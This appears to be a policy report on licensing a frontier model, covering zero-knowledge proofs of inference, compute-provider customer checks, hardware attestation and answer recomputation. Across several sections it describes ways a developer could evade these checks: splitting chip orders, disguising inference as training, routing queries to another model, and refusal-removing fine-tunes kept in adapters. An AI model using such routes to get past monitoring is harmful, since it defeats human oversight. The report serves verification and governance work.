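Progress in the autumn of 2026 was fast. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of inference by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. However, *Sable* does not hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights. FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides them. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

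| System | Largest language model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 (protected hardware) | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times a GPU's price | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 41–50 times ordinary inference | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, 16 billion per token | 70–95 times ordinary inference | Yes |

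FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100. N-1 uses 31 times as many parameters for each token. If computing time rises in proportion, a test of 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each would take about 780 chip-hours, or some $1,600 at $2 an hour, which Northlake could easily afford.

FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, while the most informative conduct tests run for hours and produce far more text. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, though a looser option checks them all. Even a full proof would show only that N-1 produced certain words. Fenwick would still need separate evidence that the practice network was set up properly and that the scoring was fair.

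Current proof systems also apply to a slightly different model from the one developers usually run. Ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that vary between machines, so the proof needs a version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's case, that version's most likely next token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. For the proof to cover the model customers use, Northlake would have to run the safety tests on the whole-number version and then sell that version.

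Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the test questions from Northlake, which has to run the model on them. Protected hardware can hide both the questions and the weights. A licensing authority should therefore use protected hardware for secret tests once that hardware can run a model of N-1's size, and keep sending people until then. Proofs suit spot checks after release better, when an inspector picks an answer and asks Northlake to prove that the committed model produced it. South and colleagues proposed such challenges to avoid having to prove every answer.

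### Changes to N-1

Northlake will keep changing N-1 after it goes on sale. A rule based only on the weights hash would require a new licence for harmless changes but not for some dangerous ones.

Compression is a common change. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks N-1 from one terabyte to 250 gigabytes and makes it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a new hash, even though the model usually, but not always, behaves much as before. Schnabl and colleagues found that the compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full model, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Their system can compress a model inside protected hardware and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The statement shows where the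 compressed file came from, but the compressed model has to be tested to find out whether it still refuses the same requests.

Fine-tuning can do much more damage with very little computing. In 2023 researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and removed most of its refusals. If Northlake fine-tunes N-1 and stores the result as a complete new model, the hash will change. But developers often store fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file that the software applies while the model runs. This leaves the main file's hash unchanged, so Harbor Cloud could verify N-1's weights even if an adapter removed its refusals.

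The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A new prompt can turn N-1 from a cautious tutor into a salesman without changing the weights. New tools matter even more, because a model that could only write text can do far more harm once it can send email, spend money or run commands on a server. The weights hash also stays the same if Northlake switches off the filters or lets the model run ten times as long before answering.

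Northlake could also publish hashes of the prompt, the filters and the list of tools, which is why the certificate records them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends proofs to cover hidden prompts and tool calls as well as the model's arithmetic. But requiring a new licence whenever one of these hashes changes would be unworkable, because companies reword prompts all the time and customers write their own.

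The law needs a definition of substantial modification instead. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning service, a new feature and the release of weights. The definition rightly includes changes that don't alter the hash. But it is circular, because Northlake must assess a change if the change makes an assessment necessary. It also doesn't clearly cover compression or a new round of fine-tuning. The bill would give officials 180 days to write proper criteria.

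Those criteria could sort changes by what they might do to the test results.

| Change to N-1 | New weights hash? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the same weights into different files | Yes | Fenwick confirms that the weights are equal, and the authority adds the new hash to the licence |
| Compressing to 4 bits | Yes | Short repeat of all three kinds of test |
| Fine-tuning by Northlake | Yes, unless stored as an adapter | Repeat of the safeguard and conduct tests |
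| Fine-tuning by a customer on Northlake's service | Yes, unless stored as an adapter | Automatic safeguard test before use |
| Rewording the system prompt | No | Northlake keeps a dated copy |
| Adding a tool that acts on outside systems | No | New conduct tests and an amended licence before use |
| Weakening a filter | No | New safeguard tests and an amended licence before use |
| Strengthening a filter | No | Immediate use, with notice to the authority within a day |

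The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Northlake could submit a similar plan with its application, which would avoid weeks of argument over each update.

Fenwick should compare each new version of N-1 with the one the board originally approved, because small changes can add up. If the rule instead allowed each update to raise the failure rate by 10% over the previous version, ten updates could multiply the rate by 2.6.

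### Expiry, suspension and revocation

The evidence about N-1 goes out of date even if the model itself doesn't change, because users discover new ways round its safeguards and better tools let it do things that the testers never saw. An expiry date makes Northlake produce fresh evidence without the authority having to prove that something has gone wrong. A six-month term is reasonable for a first stage, and two years might do for a model with a long clean record.

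Suspension is a temporary stop while the authority investigates, and should require only credible evidence of serious danger. Revocation is permanent and, except in an emergency, should follow a hearing. Good grounds for revocation include false statements in the application, an unreported substantial modification, a serious breach of the conditions, and N-1 failing new tests in ways Northlake cannot fix. Theft of the weights should not be enough by itself, unless it shows that Northlake's service is insecure, because shutting down the service would punish its customers without affecting the thief.

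The authority also needs a rule for evaluators that lose their accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to revoke a verification firm's licence if, for example, the firm lost its independence from the industry, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified proved too dangerous and it had not identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. If Fenwick lost its accreditation for taking bribes, every certificate it had signed would be suspect, whereas if its methods had only become outdated, it would still have reported its results honestly. In both cases, the authority should have another firm retest the models, starting with the most dangerous, and suspend a licence at once only where it had particular reason to doubt the result.

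Industry rules give certificate authorities 24 hours to revoke a website certificate after someone steals its key, and up to five days for many lesser problems. An AI authority would have far fewer providers to reach, so it could publish a new signed status list every hour, send urgent orders directly to a duty officer at each provider, and require confirmation within an hour.

The status list needs its own expiry time. Browsers have generally accepted a website's certificate when they couldn't reach the server that reports revocations, so an attacker who can block that connection can keep using a revoked certificate. If compute providers instead refused to run anything while the register was unreachable, an outage would stop every licensed model in the country at once. A register that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year.

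A compromise would treat new and existing deployments differently. Harbor Cloud would need a list less than two hours old to start a new deployment. If N-1 was already running, Harbor Cloud could keep running it for 24 hours after its last valid list. A short outage would then harm nobody, and an attacker who cut the connection could delay an ordinary revocation by a day at most. Because the list is signed, several organisations could host copies, which would make a complete outage unlikely. Urgent orders would still arrive by telephone, with a callback to confirm them.

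Suddenly withdrawing a model can hurt people who did nothing wrong, as Anthropic's customers found when Mythos and Fable became unavailable in June 2026. Website certificates have posed the same problem. After the DigiNotar break-in, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates by a week in the Netherlands. The government had asked for the delay because many Dutch public services used those certificates. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, found a fault in its checks that affected about three million certificates. It revoked 1.7 million of them by the deadline but left more than a million others in place for a while, because revoking them would have broken working websites.

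The status list should therefore include options in between "valid" and "stop". The authority could bar new customers, order Northlake to disconnect a dangerous tool, or allow N-1 to run only for named hospitals while they switch to something else. Customers might get 30 days' notice if N-1 has a fault that causes occasional wrong answers, but even an hour's notice may be too long if N-1 is attacking other people's computers.

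Northlake should also have to prepare for revocation before it gets a licence. It could keep its previous licensed model ready at Harbor Cloud, rehearse switching to it once a year, and let customers export their data. Developers reuse data and methods, so the older model might share N-1's fault. Customers whose work affects people's safety should therefore also have a fallback from another company or a way of working without AI.

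## What the compute provider can check from customer records and usage data

Harbor Cloud can enforce a licence, or its revocation, only if it knows which customers run covered models. It can learn a good deal about this from documents, bills and readings from its own machines, without looking at any customer's code or data, but it cannot use them to prove which model is running.

### The check, step by step

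Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the checks that banks make on their customers. With a licence lookup added, the check on Northlake would go like this:

1. Harbor Cloud establishes who Northlake is from its proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It also establishes who owns Northlake, and compares the names with government registers and sanctions lists.
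2. It asks what Northlake will run, on how many chips and for whom. A customer that plans to re-let the chips must name its own customers.
3. Above a set number of chips, Northlake must give a licence number for each covered model it will deploy, or sign a statement that it will deploy none.
4. Harbor Cloud verifies the signed licence, looks up its current status and confirms that it permits this use at this data centre.
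5. It records the licence number, the result, the time and the employee who approved the order.
6. It watches for use that does not fit Northlake's statement, such as a "training" cluster that answers requests from the internet all day.
7. It asks Northlake to explain anything that does not fit.
8. If the explanation is poor, it reports the matter to the licensing authority.
9. It suspends the service if the authority orders it to, or if the status list no longer shows a valid licence.

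The signed statement in the third step is necessary because many large customers have no licence to show. They use thousands of chips to forecast the weather, render films or run models too weak to need a licence. A false statement should be an offence, so that a dishonest customer risks prosecution as well as the loss of its account.

A customer's usage can also start below the threshold and grow past it. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending its access if it crosses the threshold without completing the checks. They expect few customers to cross it unexpectedly, because orders of this size usually go through a sales team.

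### How much hardware N-1 needs

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so N-1 needs about 10¹² operations per token. A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 30% of an H100's top speed, can therefore process about 300 tokens a second. Ten million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day need 10¹¹ tokens a day, or about 1.16 million a second. That takes about 3,900 chips, and more at busy hours, so Harbor Cloud will notice such a large customer.

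| Chips | Users served at 10,000 tokens a day | Yearly rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (two servers) | 41,000 | $280,000 |
| 100 | 260,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1,000 | 2.6 million | $18 million |
| 3,900 | 10 million | $68 million |

If Harbor Cloud asked for licences only above 1,000 chips, Northlake could serve more than two million people without showing one. A threshold of 100 chips seems better. It would affect many more customers, but filling in a form is a small burden for a company that spends $1.8 million a year on chips. The lower threshold also makes sense because smaller models need less hardware. Northlake's distilled model, with 30 billion parameters, could serve the same ten million users on about 230 chips.

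Northlake might split its order to stay below the threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that this is hard with a training run, which works best on one tightly connected cluster. If the threshold were set just above current models, a developer might need more than ten providers to stay under it while training the next generation. Serving a model is much easier to split. Each copy of N-1 fits on 16 chips and runs independently, so Northlake could spread its 3,900 chips over about 40 accounts of fewer than 100 chips each.

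Harbor Cloud can add up the usage of accounts that share an owner or a bank account. It cannot see what Northlake rents elsewhere, and US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what providers may share. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. US law makes it a crime to split bank deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, and a licensing law could treat splitting chip orders the same way.

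### What bills and machines reveal

Providers bill by the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify those records. Harbor Cloud can use them to estimate how much computing a customer has done, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Northlake trained N-1 on 40,000 chips for 87 days, or about 84 million chip-hours. Running at top speed, the chips could have performed at most 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Assuming a typical 40% of top speed lowers the estimate to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is the true figure. Counters inside the chips and readings of power use can narrow the range further.

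The estimate covers everything the customer did with the chips. Egan and Heim note that experiments and failed attempts can bring a developer's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. Harbor Cloud would therefore have to ask Northlake how much of the total went into N-1.

Compute accounting cannot identify a deployed model either. The 3,900 chips perform about 10²³ operations a day, enough to generate 10¹¹ tokens with N-1 or 1.7 × 10¹² with the small model. The traffic between chips might show that each copy of the model occupies 16 of them, which would suggest a model of about N-1's size, but a competitor's licensed model could look the same.

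Providers can more easily tell training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, sends data between them in a regular pattern and exchanges little data with the outside world. A public chatbot constantly receives requests, with more by day than by night. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six providers said they often already collected this kind of data to improve their services.

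On that basis, Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 what providers could do:

| Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and their use | High |
| Establish a large customer's identity | Likely, with a rigorous process |
| Tell large-scale training from inference | Likely |
| Estimate the amount of computing | Feasible |
| Cut off an account | High, and already common |
| Verify which code or data a job uses | Not possible without seeing them |
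| Cut off a particular model | Not possible without seeing code or data |

The last two rows are a serious problem for licensing. If the authority revoked N-1's licence and Northlake refused to comply, Harbor Cloud would have to cut off the whole account, including older licensed models that hospitals might depend on. The law could reduce the damage by requiring developers to run each covered model in a separate account. Harbor Cloud could then close N-1's account and leave the others open, though it would still rely on Northlake to have put the right model in each.

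### How accurately providers can classify jobs

Heim and colleagues cited earlier classifiers that were about 95% accurate, but warned that researchers had mostly tested them on standardised jobs they ran themselves. Three papers from 2026 test what happens when someone disguises a training run.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips working together. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training runs and retraining the classifier to detect the disguised runs. In the last round, they designed the disguises with access to the inner workings of the previous round's classifier.

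In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. The probe took ten million readings a second, and five seconds of readings were enough to classify a job as training, inference or non-AI work. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a light form of fine-tuning with ordinary inference.

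*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for signs of training in the electricity use of a whole data centre. Chips in a training run compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. The method tracks this cycle even as its speed changes.

| Test | Undisguised jobs | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% of training detected |
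| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result. But nobody has yet shown that these detection methods work on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, and other jobs with a regular rhythm can also trigger their detector.

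All three papers study how to detect training disguised as something else. Under a deployment licence, however, Northlake would want to disguise a public service as training, testing or data processing. Gargiulo and Kulp's method can recognise ordinary inference, but they did not test it on disguised inference.

Harbor Cloud could look for the model's answers in its outgoing network traffic, but text uses little bandwidth. At about four bytes a token, the text for all ten million users would average some 37 megabits a second, which a home broadband line could carry. The steady flow of requests would be more revealing than the volume of data. A service with ten million users would be publicly known, though, so the authority could ask Northlake where it runs. Usage data would help more where the public cannot see the model, as with internal deployment or a product whose maker does not say which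 model it uses.

Because the classifier can raise false alarms, Harbor Cloud should treat an alarm as a good reason to ask Northlake a question, but not to switch off its service. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. If Harbor Cloud had 500 honest customers running inference, it would wrongly flag about 15 of them at that rate. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what a false report to a regulator could do to a customer. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can set the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

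The readings also have to be genuine. Customers who rent "bare metal" machines control all the software on them and could falsify the chip's readings, so Harbor Cloud would have to rely on its own network and power meters. If Harbor Cloud and Northlake were the same company, the authority would need a meter that the company didn't control, which is the situation Kimpson and colleagues consider.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing

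In October 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed checking any customer whose computing use passed a threshold, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4. They preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, which it can't do with a chip sold abroad. Their proposal did not cover inference, so a licence check on deployed models would go further.

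In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however small, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with hacking. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted the accounts of particular foreigners, or of all customers in a particular country. At the time, providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment, and had no common standard beyond that.

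The rule never took effect. It was based on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious hackers and President Biden's order on AI, which the government rescinded in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and there appears to be no final version.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered American customers too, unlike the Commerce rule and S. 5616. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify the customer, record its business purpose and means of payment, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records of access. Northlake's 3,900 chips probably would not have triggered these duties, because at the speed they run when serving N-1, they would need about 2.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

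Congress has since concentrated on China. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), US export controls do not generally stop data centres from renting advanced chips over the internet to customers in countries where selling the chips would require a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. Such restrictions would be a large change for the industry. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have built their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

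None of these measures would require Harbor Cloud to ask Northlake for a deployment licence. But they would require much of the identity checking and record keeping that licence checks would need, so a licensing law could build on them.

### When the provider is liable

If Harbor Cloud is liable only for unlicensed models it actually knows about, it is better off not checking. Making it liable for every unlicensed model on its machines would give it reason to read customers' data and turn away any customer it has doubts about.

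The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training they had "knowledge" of, and it tried to cover deliberate ignorance. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that "knowledge" included awareness that such training was highly probable. Officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness. The Remote Access Security Act sets a lower bar, because its definition of remote access requires only negligence about whether the access is taking place.

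A rule on licence checks would be clearer if it punished the provider for skipping a step. If Harbor Cloud asked the required questions, looked up the licence and followed up any use that did not fit, Northlake alone would be liable for its lies. If Harbor Cloud ignored an obvious mismatch for months, it would pay a penalty even if it could show that nobody there knew about N-1.

The penalty has to be large, because refusing to serve N-1 would cost Harbor Cloud $68 million a year in rent. Egan and Heim draw a lesson from American banks, which from 1972 to 1985 largely ignored their duty to report large transactions, while regulators did not enforce it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

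### Cost and confidentiality

Checking customers need not cost a compute provider much. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but banks have to check a vast number of customers. Suppose Harbor Cloud has 200 customers with more than 100 chips each and spends 60 hours a year checking each one, at $100 an hour. The total is $1.2 million, or $6,000 per customer, which is about 0.3% of the rent from even the smallest of them. Rahman and Tajdari's readings do not slow the chips noticeably, whereas a more detailed monitoring method they discuss makes jobs take at least 13 times as long.

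The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the 2024 rule's effects on businesses and on users' privacy. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. These are good arguments against identifying every foreigner who rents a server, but they are weaker against a check that starts at 100 advanced chips, because nearly all customers at that scale are companies.

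Large foreign customers would still have reason to worry about what the US government might learn. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest agreements under which a provider would report on a customer to the customer's own government. That might reassure a German company, but it would be a poor way to enforce a US licence if the German government had no interest in enforcing it.

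Some critics wanted an alternative to identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on programmes to deter abuse, which could have earned a provider an exemption from the checks. This approach makes sense against hackers, because they can give false names. Such a programme could not replace the identity check for N-1, because Harbor Cloud has to know that the company presenting the licence is the one that holds it.

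Northlake also has secrets to protect from Harbor Cloud. Its usage data could show when it is training a new model, roughly how large the model is and when a launch is near. Several of the largest providers develop their own models and would find this very useful. Privacy law gives Northlake limited help, since the European Union's data protection rules protect people much more than companies. The licensing law should let only the provider's compliance staff use the data, and only for the check, and should set a date for deleting it. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government only when they reasonably suspect a violation, instead of sending it all their data.

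### Wrongful refusals

Harbor Cloud will sometimes refuse a customer that has done nothing wrong. An owner may share a name with someone on a sanctions list, or the authority may have entered the wrong hash. Northlake is big enough to get such a mistake corrected quickly, but Harbor Cloud may find it cheaper to drop a start-up renting 120 chips than to investigate. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and charities because the checks cost more than the business was worth.

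A compute provider such as Harbor Cloud has less room to refuse customers wrongly when it looks up a licence than when it judges risk, as long as the law forbids it to refuse a customer with a valid licence on licensing grounds. Harbor Cloud should have to give written reasons for a refusal or suspension within a day, and the licensing authority should have staff on duty who can confirm a licence or correct an entry. If Harbor Cloud only suspects a breach, it could refuse extra chips while it waits for an explanation and leave the existing service running. If a wrongful suspension causes losses, the authority should pay when its list was wrong, and Harbor Cloud should pay when it did not follow the required steps.

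Customers that need no licence are harder to protect, because they have no register entry to show the provider. If Harbor Cloud suspects that a start-up's model needs a licence, the start-up might have no quick way to prove otherwise. The authority could let the start-up apply for a signed statement that includes the model's hash and confirms that the model needs no licence. The start-up could then show this statement to any provider.

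## How to check that the model running is the licensed one

The hash in N-1's licence identifies the licensed file, but it doesn't show which file Northlake has loaded onto Harbor Cloud's chips. Northlake might load a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, a fine-tuned version that refuses fewer requests, or a newer model whose licence is still pending.

A company could also run something other than the licensed model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2 scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use. A bug in Anthropic's own service made its output worse for weeks before anyone noticed.

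Harbor Cloud can check whether the running model matches the licensed one by inspecting the machine or the model's answers. Chip makers could also build chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed, but this would control how much the chips compute, not which model they run.

### Attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a processor measures the software it loads at startup, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. Confidential computing adds encryption, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is running. The same kind of protected hardware could run Fenwick's tests without exposing N-1's weights.

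In the design that Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* sets out, the developer supplies encrypted weights and a machine image, which is a file containing all the software the machine starts with. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation. With a licence check added, N-1 would go through these steps:

1. Fenwick inspects the machine image, and the authority adds the image's hash to the licence. The image contains the software that runs N-1, version 3.2 of the safety filters, and N-1's own hash.
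2. Northlake sends Harbor Cloud the image and the encrypted weights. Harbor Cloud starts the image on protected hardware.
3. Harbor Cloud sends the machine a random number, which must appear in the signed reports so that nobody can reuse old ones. The main processor signs a report on the machine image, and each AI chip signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
4. Harbor Cloud checks the signatures against the chip makers' public keys and compares the measurements with the licence.
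5. If everything matches, the key service releases the key. The software in the image decrypts the weights, hashes them, and stops if the result is not N-1's hash.
6. Harbor Cloud connects the machine to the internet. It repeats the check whenever the machine restarts.

The fifth step is necessary because the AI chip's report does not identify the model. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields such as the chip type, the firmware version, and whether secure boot is on (secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software). According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and fuses, and Nvidia's attestation does not directly check the driver on the main computer. The link to N-1 therefore depends on the software in the image, which the main processor measures. Tinfoil,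 a company that hosts models on protected hardware, already fixes the hashes of the firmware, the machine image and the weights in this way. Intel advises checking the main processor and the AI chip together, because checking only the AI chip is less secure.

### Who has to be trusted

Nvidia designed this exchange to protect the developer's weights from the compute provider. A licence check has to guard against the developer, but Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model's developer among the threats the design does not cover. Northlake could write an image that contains N-1's hash but never uses it.

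Someone other than Northlake therefore has to inspect the image. Fenwick could read the source code, build the image itself and confirm that it gets the same hash. It would also have to make sure the software blocks unapproved adapters, which the weights hash does not cover. Every security patch changes the image's hash, so Fenwick would need a fast procedure for approving patches that don't change the model.

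Withholding N-1's decryption key would stop a thief who had stolen the encrypted file, or a dishonest employee at Harbor Cloud, from running the model. It would not stop Northlake, which has unencrypted copies of all its models and can encrypt any of them with a new key.

Network access is a better way to enforce the check, because Harbor Cloud controls it. Under Nvidia's design the provider can still switch a machine off, block its network or refuse to start it. Harbor Cloud could refuse to connect any large inference job to the internet unless it has either a report that matches a current licence or proof that the model doesn't need one. If the authority revoked N-1's licence, Harbor Cloud could cut off N-1 and leave Northlake's other models running. Unlike usage data, attestation would make this possible without showing Harbor Cloud any of Northlake's code or data.

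A matching report still doesn't show that N-1 produced the answers customers receive. Northlake could pass the check with N-1 and have the machine forward customers' questions to a different model on another machine. The approved image can reduce this risk by limiting which other machines it contacts, and Fenwick can also test the answers customers receive.

### What protected chips can do in 2026

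According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data passing between the main processor and the AI chip, but not the AI chip's memory. The direct links between H100s are also unprotected, so a model as large as N-1 would have to send data between chips through the main processor, which is slower.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links. A server with eight B200 chips has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for N-1's one terabyte of weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a 229-billion-parameter model on such a server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the model's output by about 3% on eight chips and 1.5% on four.

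The protection slowed badly configured software much more. On a single chip, a standard program for running models lost 34–39% of its output, because the protection forced the chip to wait while the program copied back each new token. Modifying the software removed almost all of that loss. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful.

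*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger slowdown on an older H100. A model with 7 billion parameters produced 17.7% more text per second without the protection than with it, and a model with 30 billion produced 21.1% more. With the protection on, users waited 22% longer for the first token from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one.

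Serving N-1's ten million users takes 3,900 chips. A 3% loss would require about 120 more and add $2 million a year to Northlake's rent, while a 21% gap would require about 820 more and add $14 million. Northlake could afford either, but the higher cost would give it a reason to lobby against the check. These estimates are rough because neither study tested a model that uses 500 billion parameters for every token. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time that attestation takes.

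Companies already sell services built on this hardware. The model developer Cohere offers one in which Intel acts as the independent checker, as its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons to adopt the technology, so a licensing law would add a requirement to equipment that some developers want anyway.

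Equipment for very large models is newer. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia's partners would start selling it in the second half of the year. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference in June, described attesting dozens of AI chips, processors and switches as a single system as a challenge. The set-up in Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has eight smaller cards that each work alone, and N-1 would not fit on one of them. Harbor Cloud could probably build an attested service for N-1 in 2026, but it would have to do much of the engineering itself.

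Attestation can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that the check on the AI chip might report a mismatched measurement, which customers can work around by fully stopping and restarting the machine. Harbor Cloud should therefore try a restart before it reports Northlake to the authority.

### How reliable the protection is

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own hardware security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Some products have improved, such as iPhones, which are much harder to break into than they were ten years ago. But hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip makers seldom invite the best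 outside laboratories to attack their designs.

A manufacturer can fix some flaws with a software update, but usually not a flaw in the chip itself. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. No authority would order that because of one flaw, so the authority would have to keep accepting reports from the flawed chips, knowing that someone could falsify those reports.

The check also depends on trusting the chip makers. Census Labs, a security firm, examined early versions of Google's protected machines with H100 chips. Basic attestation worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify some of the firmware that everything else relied on, and the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. If someone stole a chip maker's signing key, Harbor Cloud could not tell a forged report from a real one.

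Nvidia also excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing that can leak a secret). Physical attacks matter much more when the developer owns the data centre than when it rents from an independent provider, because Northlake's engineers, for example, cannot get at Harbor Cloud's machines. The authority could respond with cameras, sealed server cases and surprise inspections.

How strong the protection must be depends on who might attack it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that confidential computing can already support some kinds of verification but is probably not secure against every government. A company that would lose its licence and face prosecution is easier to deter than a government hiding a weapons programme. For an ordinary domestic licence, today's hardware seems good enough to be useful, provided it is not the only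 check.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Fenwick can also check N-1's answers by running the licensed model on the same questions. But a model's answers vary even when nobody has changed anything, because rounding depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model with its deliberate randomness switched off answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

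The Token-DiFR method uses the way models choose words. The model computes a score for each possible next token. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model and seed can reproduce them.

Suppose Northlake's machine chose "river", and Fenwick's copy of N-1 gives "river" a total of 9.42 and "stream" a total of 9.43. Rounding could easily explain why the two choices differ. If "stream" were three points ahead, the answer would probably have come from another model. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had followed the rules.

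For N-1, the check could work like this:

1. Northlake records each question, answer and seed. Every hour it sends Harbor Cloud a hash of the new records, so that it cannot alter them later.
2. Fenwick picks answers at random and asks for the records.
3. Fenwick feeds each question and answer into the licensed N-1 on chips it trusts. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer was, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
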